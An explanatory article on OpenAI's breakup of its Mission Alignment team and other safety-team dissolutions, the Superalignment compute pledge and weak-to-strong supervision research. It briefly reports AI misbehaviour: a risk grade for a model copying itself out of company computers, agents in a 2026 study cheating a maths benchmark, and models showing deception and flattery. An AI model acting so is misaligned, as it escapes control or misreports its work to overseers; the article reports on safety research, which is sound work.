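# OpenAI's February 2026 breakup of its Mission Alignment team and its other safety-team dissolutions

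## What happened in February 2026?

In early 2026, OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The technology newsletter Platformer made the breakup public on 11 February 2026 in a column titled *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI explained the change by saying that fast-moving companies reorganize routinely.

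Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks", which most likely means January or the first days of February. Some outlets that picked up the story treated the date of the report as the date of the breakup. Çıtak (2026), for example, wrote in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI disbanded the team on Wednesday, the day of the report.

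Platformer's columnist discloses having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. This matters less because OpenAI confirmed the core of the story. A spokesperson said the team's members had moved to different roles with similar work, according to the AI news site Data Phoenix, but OpenAI did not disclose which roles. Platformer puts the team at seven people, while Data Phoenix and Çıtak give six or seven. The difference may depend on whether Achiam is counted.

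Published reports mostly paraphrased OpenAI's explanation. Data Phoenix referred to routine reorganizations within a fast-moving company, and Çıtak to restructuring that is common in high-growth technology firms. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) quotes only the words "routine reorganisation". The three accounts agree in substance, but no single wording should be given much weight.

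Achiam announced the new job the same Wednesday in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a post in OpenAI's policy newsletter. He wrote that he would support the company's mission by "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He had been at OpenAI for more than eight years, first as a safety researcher and most recently as Head of Mission Alignment. In the post, he did not mention that the Mission Alignment team had ended. He named one collaborator, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. The two planned to publish research on the large changes that AI might bring, starting with international security and the effects of letting AI systems "think" longer about a problem.

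Achiam's job as futurist was aimed at people outside OpenAI. OpenAI had described Mission Alignment as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission, so the work aimed at employees had to continue somewhere else if it continued at all. Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### The mission, AGI and two kinds of alignment

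OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is the company's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead describes the first AGI as one point in a longer development. Superintelligence is a further stage, which Fortune (2024) described as AI more capable than all humans combined and called "even more speculative than AGI".

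In AI research, "alignment" is technical work on AI systems. OpenAI defines it as making them "behave as intended" and keeping them responsive to human oversight. If a user asks an AI agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the files, that is a small failure of alignment. "Mission alignment" is about whether OpenAI's actions serve the mission it has set itself. A company could build a perfectly aligned model and still fail its mission by selling the model in ways that enrich a few customers and leave most people worse off.

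Coverage in February often blurred this distinction. Panda wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, which describes alignment in the technical sense. Platformer wrote that the team existed to promote the company's mission. Çıtak gave it both jobs, communicating OpenAI's goals and making sure that AGI follows human intent in high-stakes situations. A reader of Panda's account would think OpenAI had closed a research group, while a reader of Platformer's would think of something closer to internal communications.

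OpenAI's definition of "safety" does not settle which is closer, because it is broad enough to include a team that never works on models. The company defines safety as the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones.

### How OpenAI divided its safety work in late 2023

The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* describes how OpenAI had, by the end of 2023, divided its work on AI risks among three teams according to how advanced the AI was. Safety Systems dealt with models already in use. Preparedness evaluated frontier models, the most capable ones OpenAI was building. Superalignment worked on the threats that a future superintelligence might pose.

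Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, divided the teams' work differently in a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023). He placed risks on a spectrum according to who does the harm. Safety Systems handled "bad people exploiting our systems" at one end, and Superalignment handled bad AIs harming people at the other. Preparedness handled what remained, "bad people doing bad things with AI". Taken literally, that phrase also covers the risks assigned to Safety Systems, but Preparedness seems to have differed in its time frame. Madry wanted his team to measure how dangerous AI was at present, keep measuring, and forecast how the danger would grow, so that the company would not be surprised to find a model already doing harm.

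OpenAI set out how the teams were to work together in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it published on 18 December of that year. The framework is about catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. The procedure ran roughly as follows:

- Preparedness would test models for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, persuasion, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.
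- It would grade each danger as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after.
- It would collect proposals for safeguards from other teams, Safety Systems and Superalignment among them, and report to a Safety Advisory Group that drew its members from across the company.
- The advisory group would help OpenAI's leadership and board to decide. The company would deploy only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would go on developing only those that scored high or lower.

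The Decoder reports an example from OpenAI in which a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. After staff add safeguards, the model is graded again and scores medium, which is low enough for release.

The teams' responsibilities overlapped. Autonomy was one of the four dangers that Preparedness tracked, and OpenAI's "critical" grade for it included a model that could copy itself out of the company's computers despite their security. That could happen without anyone malicious being involved, so it belongs at Superalignment's end of Madry's spectrum, but Preparedness had the job of testing for it. When one of these teams ended, another could already be working on part of its subject, so the end of a team is weak evidence on its own that the work has stopped. The overlap also makes it hard for outsiders to work out where the rest of the subject went.

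All of this was also internal. A member of Madry's audience objected that an advisory group of only OpenAI staff had a clear selection bias. Madry granted that people with similar experiences fall into groupthink, but said that the group existed to guide the company's own decisions and that OpenAI got outside views in other ways. OpenAI called the framework "a living document" and could revise both it and the teams it named.

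AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were not part of this three-way split. AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI. Mission Alignment did not yet exist in late 2023.

### The five teams

When a team is dissolved, it no longer exists as a unit with its own name and leader, but its people may stay and its work may continue elsewhere. For instance, when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it moved the remaining members into its broader research, as Fortune (2024) reported that May. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (The Next Web, 2026) covers the later dissolutions and the leaders of Safety Systems.

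| Team | Purpose | Leader | Start | Reported end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safe deployment of OpenAI's models | Lilian Weng; Johannes Heidecke from 2024; Saachi Jain from July 2026, at first as interim head | By late 2023 | None. Since July 2026 it has reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| Superalignment | Finding ways to align AI much smarter than humans | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 | May 2024 |
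| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from frontier models | Aleksander Madry at the start; Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | October 2023 | **Disputed.** End of July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Before October 2024 | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission and explaining it to staff and the public | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 | In the weeks before 11 February 2026 |

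The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about what counts as disbanding it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the Financial Times report and, on 18 August, added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists in addition to those people.

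The five teams never all existed at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced the same day that they were leaving. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment four months earlier and would dissolve AGI Readiness about a month later. Superalignment researched how to control a future technology, while Mission Alignment, by OpenAI's account, explained the company's mission to people. These stated purposes do not support the description of Mission Alignment in TNW's July article as the successor of Superalignment, although the order of events allows it.

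The number of safety teams OpenAI has closed depends partly on whether one accepts the label, and press counts differ. Data Phoenix and Panda both called the February breakup the second, after Superalignment, which leaves out AGI Readiness. In August TNW counted Preparedness as the third, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which leaves out Mission Alignment, although TNW had listed it among the disbanded teams a month earlier. If every team reported to have closed is counted, Mission Alignment was the third, and Preparedness would be the fourth if the Financial Times is right.

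## What did the Mission Alignment team do, and was it a safety team?

Mission Alignment started as a job for one person. On 25 September 2024, in a note to OpenAI's staff about the departures of Murati, McGrew and Zoph, Altman made Achiam Head of Mission Alignment. Achiam would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right", so that OpenAI would be in a position to succeed at its mission. He would report directly to Altman, as would new senior vice president of research Mark Chen, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and three others. Altman did not mention a team, a research programme or any say over OpenAI's products. Platformer treats the note as the announcement of the team, which is reasonable in hindsight, but OpenAI has not said when the other members joined.

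Most of the note was about the departures. Altman wrote that Murati had told him only that morning that she was leaving. He would not pretend that so abrupt a change was natural (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, Fortune). According to Hetzner, OpenAI was then planning to end its nonprofit parent's control of the company and seeking money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. Employees had some reason to ask whether the mission still came first, and a senior appointment with "mission" in the title may have been partly an answer to them, though Altman did not say so. He also wrote that he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical parts of OpenAI and now looked forward to technical and product work, just as Achiam, who would report to him, was taking charge of culture.

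### What OpenAI and Achiam said about the work

After the breakup, OpenAI said the team's "support function" was to explain the mission and the impact of AI. Data Phoenix says the team also kept OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission. That is quite a different job from explaining it, because someone who checks whether a product plan serves the mission may have to tell a more powerful colleague that the plan is wrong. The checking job is closer to what Altman wrote in 2024, but Data Phoenix gives no example of the team doing it.

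Achiam gave a fuller account in late February 2026, in a talk for the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he recalls thinking about how the technology could help OpenAI fulfil its mission. He had concentrated on these subjects:

- what AI might do to international security
- how philanthropies could use AI to help people
- what new kinds of risk might go beyond present safety frameworks

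He had also spent a lot of time listening to people who do not work in AI talk about how they make ends meet and find time for their families. In its biography for the talk, OpenAI credits him with "defining and evangelizing the mission". Evangelizing fits the idea of a support function, but someone who helps define the mission can also influence what the company counts as success.

Achiam's account is compatible with OpenAI's, since he described only his own work. The other members may have worked on internal communication while he thought about international security, but there is almost no public information about what they did.

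Both accounts also come from interested parties. OpenAI had just closed the team and had a reason to make it sound minor. Achiam was introducing his new job at a company event, where a colleague from OpenAI's Global Affairs staff asked the questions. Altman wrote his sentence before there was a breakup to defend, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intended. It suggests a wider job than a support function, though a single sentence is limited evidence.

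### The confusion with the Alignment research team

Panda described Mission Alignment's purpose as keeping models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which closely matches OpenAI's description of another team. In its job advert *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI describes its Alignment research team as dedicated to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The same sentence appeared in a job board's copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Alignment* on 19 September 2024. That was six days before Altman announced Achiam's appointment, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have written it about Achiam's team.

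Çıtak claims that the team made sure AGI follows human intent in high-stakes situations. This closely matches the same advert, where OpenAI described methods that let AI "robustly follow human intent" in scenarios that may be "adversarial or high-stakes".

The wording may have spread through the technology site TechCrunch, which covered the breakup on 11 February. The opening of its story, as reposted on the website Ftrain, describes a team "designed to communicate the company's mission" to the public and to employees. But the story's web address still contains the words "focused on safe and trustworthy AI development". News sites usually create the address from the first headline and don't change it later, so TechCrunch probably published one description and then replaced it. If so, outlets that had already copied the first version kept the error. This is an inference from matching phrases,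 but they match so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

The two teams did very different work. According to the advert, members of the Alignment team design experiments on the models. They build tests that measure risks, study how alignment holds up as models get more computing power and adversaries get more resources, and look for ways for people to supervise systems doing very complex tasks. Achiam describes no similar work by Mission Alignment.

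The Alignment team existed alongside Mission Alignment and continued after the breakup. In December 2025, about two months before the breakup became public, OpenAI started a blog for alignment research. A member of the Alignment team introduced it in a forum post, *Announcing*. They wrote that there was more safety research at OpenAI than expected, but that much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog. The new blog's first post, *Hello World*, listed Alignment and Safety Systems as teams that were hiring.

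OpenAI was still recruiting for the Alignment team in mid-2026. One advert, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, is for a job in a group that builds systems to supervise AI agents, including tools that review code and monitor the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another, *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, is for someone to take on alignment and safety priorities "that don't otherwise have an owner". Adverts are poor evidence of a team's size or influence, but these are enough to show that OpenAI did not close its alignment research group in February 2026, although a reader of Panda's article would have concluded that it did.

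### Could the team stop a release?

There is no public evidence that Mission Alignment reviewed models before release or could block a release. OpenAI set out its release procedure in December 2023, before the team existed. It could have added the team to that procedure later, but neither OpenAI nor Achiam has said that it did.

Two Chinese news reports from July 2026 do imply that Achiam once had such a power. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, for the business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) wrote that after February Achiam held a nominal post away from front-line product safety and no longer had the right to review new products before launch. A day later, in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, for the technology outlet Leiphone, 徐 (2026) wrote that Achiam no longer had a veto over actual business.

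These claims deserve little weight. 吕 names no source for the review power, and 徐 cites unnamed Silicon Valley analysts. The claims also differ, because a right to review a product is weaker than a right to veto it. Both appeared five months after the breakup, and neither writer mentions a product Achiam reviewed, delayed or stopped. 吕 also lists Murati, the former chief technology officer, among the people responsible for technical safety and alignment who had left OpenAI, which suggests that 吕 is imprecise about who did safety work there.

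Achiam described his influence modestly. In the Forum talk, he said that OpenAI constantly faces complicated questions about how its technology will appear in the world, and that he liked to join those conversations and "give my two cents", encouraging colleagues to take an opportunity or address a risk. He was talking about the futurist job, so he may have had more power before, though he did not mention losing any.

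Achiam's main asset as Head of Mission Alignment was probably his direct access to Altman, the chief executive. If he thought a launch should wait, he could presumably tell Altman, who could agree or go ahead anyway. Such influence can matter a good deal, but it leaves little evidence and depends on the two people involved.

### A broad or a narrow idea of safety

Mission Alignment was a safety-oriented team in the broad sense that its stated purpose concerned the risks or social effects of AI. OpenAI described its work as explaining AI's impact, and Achiam worked on risks that existing frameworks might miss. It was not a safety team in the sense that Superalignment or Preparedness was, because as far as outsiders can tell, it did not research how to control AI systems or test models for dangerous abilities.

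Achiam would probably object to the narrow definition, and his career helps explain why. He studied physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida, hoping at first to work on faster-than-light travel, and then decided that AI might help solve such problems. He earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, with the AI researcher Pieter Abbeel, working on how AI systems can explore safely during reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and became a full-time employee that December. He did technical safety research there and made Spinning Up in Deep RL, a set of free teaching materials on reinforcement learning.

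He told the Forum that he had gradually come to think some safety questions have no technical answer, such as whether a risk is acceptable, which society has to negotiate. In his view, people first tell each other which outcomes they would accept, then gradually turn those views into specifications that everyone agrees on, which engineers build into the technology. For example, a chatbot that gives medical advice might be wrong once in a thousand answers. Engineers can measure and reduce that rate, but they cannot work out from the measurement how many errors patients should tolerate.

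On this view, Mission Alignment worked on the early stages of safety and the research teams worked on the later ones. This is a reasonable argument for having such a team, but it is weaker as a description of what the team achieved, because Achiam gave no example of a question the team had taken from public discussion to a working safeguard. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the team's ideas reached the engineers.

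### Where the people and the work went

Dataconomy, which published Çıtak's article, described the members' undisclosed moves as part of a wider shift in which OpenAI was spreading safety and mission-related functions across its research and product departments instead of keeping a dedicated support unit. 吕 similarly wrote that safety staff had moved from an independent team into the business lines. Neither account includes a name or a destination, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the "similar work" the company mentioned means, for example, advising a product team on the social effects of a feature or writing internal announcements.

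Achiam is the exception, as his work after the breakup is partly public. In the Forum talk he called the chief futurist job "novel and experimental". He described an "office" in which he worked with the physicist Jason Pruet, and he named no other staff. He wanted to think through AI's effects on social life, the economy, science and technology, and security. He hoped the two of them would publish a long explanation of one important idea about every two weeks. Part of the job was still internal, since his idea of a good week included writing for colleagues as well as for the public.

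In his February post, Achiam used the World Wide Web to illustrate the unexpected effects he wanted to study. The web brought online shopping and, decades later, made it possible to download designs for 3D-printed guns.

In the Forum talk, Achiam explained why the post's other theme, letting AI systems "think" for longer, matters for international security. Longer thinking takes more computing power and tends to give better answers. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead will nearly always beat one that looks five ahead. If two rival countries both use AI for strategic advice, the one with more computing power can let its systems think further ahead and will probably come up with the better plan. Each country therefore has a reason to match or overtake the other's computing power. But a country that gets too far ahead becomes a threat to its rivals, who may react dangerously. Achiam compared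 this to the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to work out how nuclear weapons and missiles changed how to win a conflict and how to stop one from escalating. He wanted similar research on AI.

Achiam's first product in the new job was a paper on AI and international security, which he wrote with others at OpenAI, including Pruet, Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. In the newsletter that carried Achiam's announcement, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the paper's central point is that uncertainty about AI's effect on global security is itself a source of strategic risk. Some experts expect slow progress and others expect sudden jumps, and the wider the range of plausible futures, the easier it is for governments to miscalculate. Baker concluded that governments should not wait for certainty before adapting. That conclusion also suits OpenAI's interests, since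 the company wants governments to use its products.

The paper's timing is some evidence for OpenAI's claim that work continued. Baker presented it as Achiam's work in his new role, but OpenAI announced the paper and the role in the same newsletter. Several people cannot have written a long policy paper in a day, and Achiam had already been working on international security as Head of Mission Alignment, so he most likely brought the subject with him. The timing is not evidence about the other members' work.

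### Achiam's testimony and departure

Achiam described the futurist job again in May 2026, when he testified for OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk contended that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. According to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, Achiam said he worked on the safe deployment of advanced AI in the future and on keeping the world safe from the technology. That sounds more like a safety job than the one he announced in February, when he wrote about studying how the world would change. The setting may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI wanted to show that it was still serving its mission.

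The testimony is better known for Achiam's account of a 2018 staff meeting, where Musk said he was leaving OpenAI's board and wanted to move faster towards AGI on his own. Achiam told him that a race to build AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden donkey and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." 徐 notes that some of those colleagues went on to found Anthropic.

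Achiam then told the court that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and to its mission. His testimony is relevant because he had led the Mission Alignment team and had lost it only months earlier. His willingness to challenge Musk in 2018 makes it less likely that he was just saying what his employer wanted. But he still worked at OpenAI and had a lot of money at stake. Under cross-examination, he agreed that his equity in the company had been worth more than $10 million.

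He announced on 7 July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, less than five months after becoming chief futurist. His last working day was to be 24 July, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. 吕 reported that he gave no specific cause and called the decision the result of long reflection. He said AI's potential had been something like a secret when he joined, but now that the whole world knew about it, he thought he could also pursue the mission outside a leading AI company. He did not publicly blame the end of his team.

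Axios counted his exit among several from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that summer. The same month, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported a plan to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. OpenAI had not announced a new chief futurist when 吕 wrote about the departure.

### Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team

By then OpenAI had hired Dean Ball for a related job. Ball, a former White House adviser and a main drafter of the US government's AI Action Plan, announced on 18 June 2026 that he would join on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), he described a small new team that would report to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. It would shape the company's policy on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, jobs, and relations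 between AI companies, governments and society. Ball would work with technical staff, lawyers and the Preparedness team on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance.

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the team's first blog post, is mainly about the concentration of power. Ball argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to run the state, and workers to earn the income that the state taxes. If machines can do all of this, a government may no longer need most of its citizens, and elections could continue while people lose any real say. Ball does not think the answer is to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any individual can easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. The team wants to work out which laws and institutions would stop any small group from dominating. Ball notes that the views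 in the post are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Ball's job overlaps a good deal with what Achiam had been doing. Both men led small groups that thought about how AI would change the economy, the state and security over the long term, and both planned to publish as they went. 智东西 reported that they would have a short handover between Ball's arrival on 6 July and Achiam's last day, which suggests that OpenAI saw some connection between the jobs. But Ball announced his job almost three weeks before Achiam announced his departure, so OpenAI did not create the new team simply to fill the gap Achiam left.

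But Ball focuses on law and political institutions, while Achiam's interests were more scattered and included philanthropy, which is not on Ball's list. Ball's post also draws heavily on the US Constitution. Achiam reported to Altman as Head of Mission Alignment, while Ball reports to Kwon. Ball has an explicit role in internal governance, which is more specific than anything OpenAI published about Mission Alignment's powers, although he does not claim a veto either. His description of the team does not include explaining the mission to OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether any of Achiam's former colleagues still do that.

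## What was the Superalignment team promised, and why did it end?

Superalignment had a technical problem to solve, a four-year deadline and a public promise of computing power. This makes it easier to compare what OpenAI said about the team with what happened to it than it is for Mission Alignment, which never had a published goal that outsiders could check.

The team was working on the problem that people cannot reliably check the work of a system much smarter than they are. Companies such as OpenAI shape their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But if a future system wrote a million lines of complicated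 code, a reviewer could not tell whether all of it was safe to run, and might approve it because it looked right. Training on that approval would teach the system to write code that looks right, whether or not it is safe.

OpenAI admitted in its launch announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI. It expected its existing methods to stop working at that level and thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

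### The plan and the deadline

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. The team was not going to align a superintelligence directly. It would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use huge amounts of computing power to have such systems do the rest of the work. To make sure that the first automated researcher was itself aligned, the team planned to:

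- train it with the help of other AI systems that assist people in judging difficult work, and study how models carry over what people taught them to tasks people cannot judge
- search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model
- test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's methods caught them.

The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI called this very ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. Its standard for success was to produce evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

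Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. Leike said that most of his previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). So when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment ten months after launching it, the company also broke up most of its earlier alignment team.

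### How much computing power did OpenAI promise?

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same announcement. Near the top, it said it was starting the team and dedicating 20% of the compute (computing power) it had secured so far "to this effort". Further down, it promised that 20% of the compute "secured to date" would go, over four years, to the problem of superintelligence alignment. There it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Most readers would take the first version to mean that the compute was for the team, but the second allows OpenAI to give some of it to others working on the same problem.

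Neither version includes a schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. That number is invented, but the proportions follow from the three readings:

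| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 chips | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% a year | 5,000 chips | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Little at first, the bulk at the end | 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 |

The team was dissolved within its first year, so only the first column applied to it. The largest amount in that column is twenty times the smallest.

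The words "secured to date" also limited the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, to a million chips in this example, alignment would get only 2% of the total even on the most generous reading. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include everything the company was going to buy. Leike shortened the pledge on Twitter to "20% of compute", which he said was "not a small amount".

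OpenAI could have removed most of the doubt by publishing a chip count or a yearly budget. It may have chosen not to because such figures are commercially sensitive, but without them nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), on 14 December 2023. To study the supervision of superhuman systems before such systems existed, they used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. They asked whether the small model could teach the larger one to outperform its teacher.

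There is some reason to expect that it could. A large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining on huge amounts of text, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do rather than give it new abilities. But the large model might instead learn to copy the teacher, including its mistakes.

In the experiment, the researchers first trained a small model on correct answers, which made it a passable but unreliable supervisor, and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor, and called this result the ceiling.

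Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. In one of the paper's tests, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition model, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A stronger model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR was 41.5%.

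A high PGR does not mean that the student is good at the task. AlexNet also taught a second student, which had a higher PGR of 57.8% but classified only 60.7% of the images correctly. This student's ceiling was 63.7%, so the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the ceiling was smaller.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

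| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size, each of which taught the next |
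| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the human preferences: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence method trains the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, instead of on the label alone. For the largest students, the weight on their own answer rose to 75%. At that weight, if the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it a high probability that rounds to 100%, the target is a quarter of 30% plus three quarters of 100%, or 82.5%. The student can therefore keep an answer that differs from the supervisor's when its confidence is fairly high, and Burns and colleagues found that it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

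These results were encouraging, but the method did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how OpenAI aligned ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary for a wider audience, says that the confidence method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

A more serious worry is that the comparison may make the method look better than it is. Large models were rather bad at copying the particular mistakes of small models. A superhuman system trained on a vast amount of human writing might be very good at predicting human mistakes, and could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that copying it was trivial. The average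 PGR fell from around 20% to almost zero. With the confidence method, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. The test is artificial, but it suggests that the good results depended heavily on how hard the supervisor was to imitate.

The researchers also pointed out that their large models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining, with answers written by people. A system whose knowledge goes beyond anything people have written would not have that help.

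### Where the research stands now

OpenAI released code with the paper and started a $10 million grant programme for research on aligning superhuman AI. Other groups quickly took up the idea. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites more than a dozen follow-ups, on subjects from image models to debates between AI systems. But when the research group EleutherAI tried various ways of improving the student, only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

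Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, also worked on a follow-up at Anthropic in 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings with one another. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

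That nearly closes the gap on a task similar to the one where the 2023 methods did worst, but only with two small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they applied the idea badly. The agents also found ways to cheat. On a set of maths problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was usually right, which let them score well without solving the supervision problem.

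In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents trained models to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery of the user. One agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on those faults close to the released model's. This is a limited version of what the Superalignment team set out to build in 2023, because correcting faults that researchers can already describe and measure is easier to automate than supervising a system nobody can check.

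### From the board crisis to the dissolution

The team's political position had changed before its first paper appeared. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Altman and removed Brockman as its chairman. Sutskever was on the board and, according to Kahn, voted for the firing and gave Altman the news. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

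Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. Some reports said he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no role in directing it after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about computing power.

That left Leike to run the team. Fast Company Middle East noted that his name was missing from the open letter in which many employees threatened to leave and work with Altman elsewhere, but on 20 November he posted that he thought the board should resign.

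Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and criticized the company. In posts on 17 May, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached "a breaking point". Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

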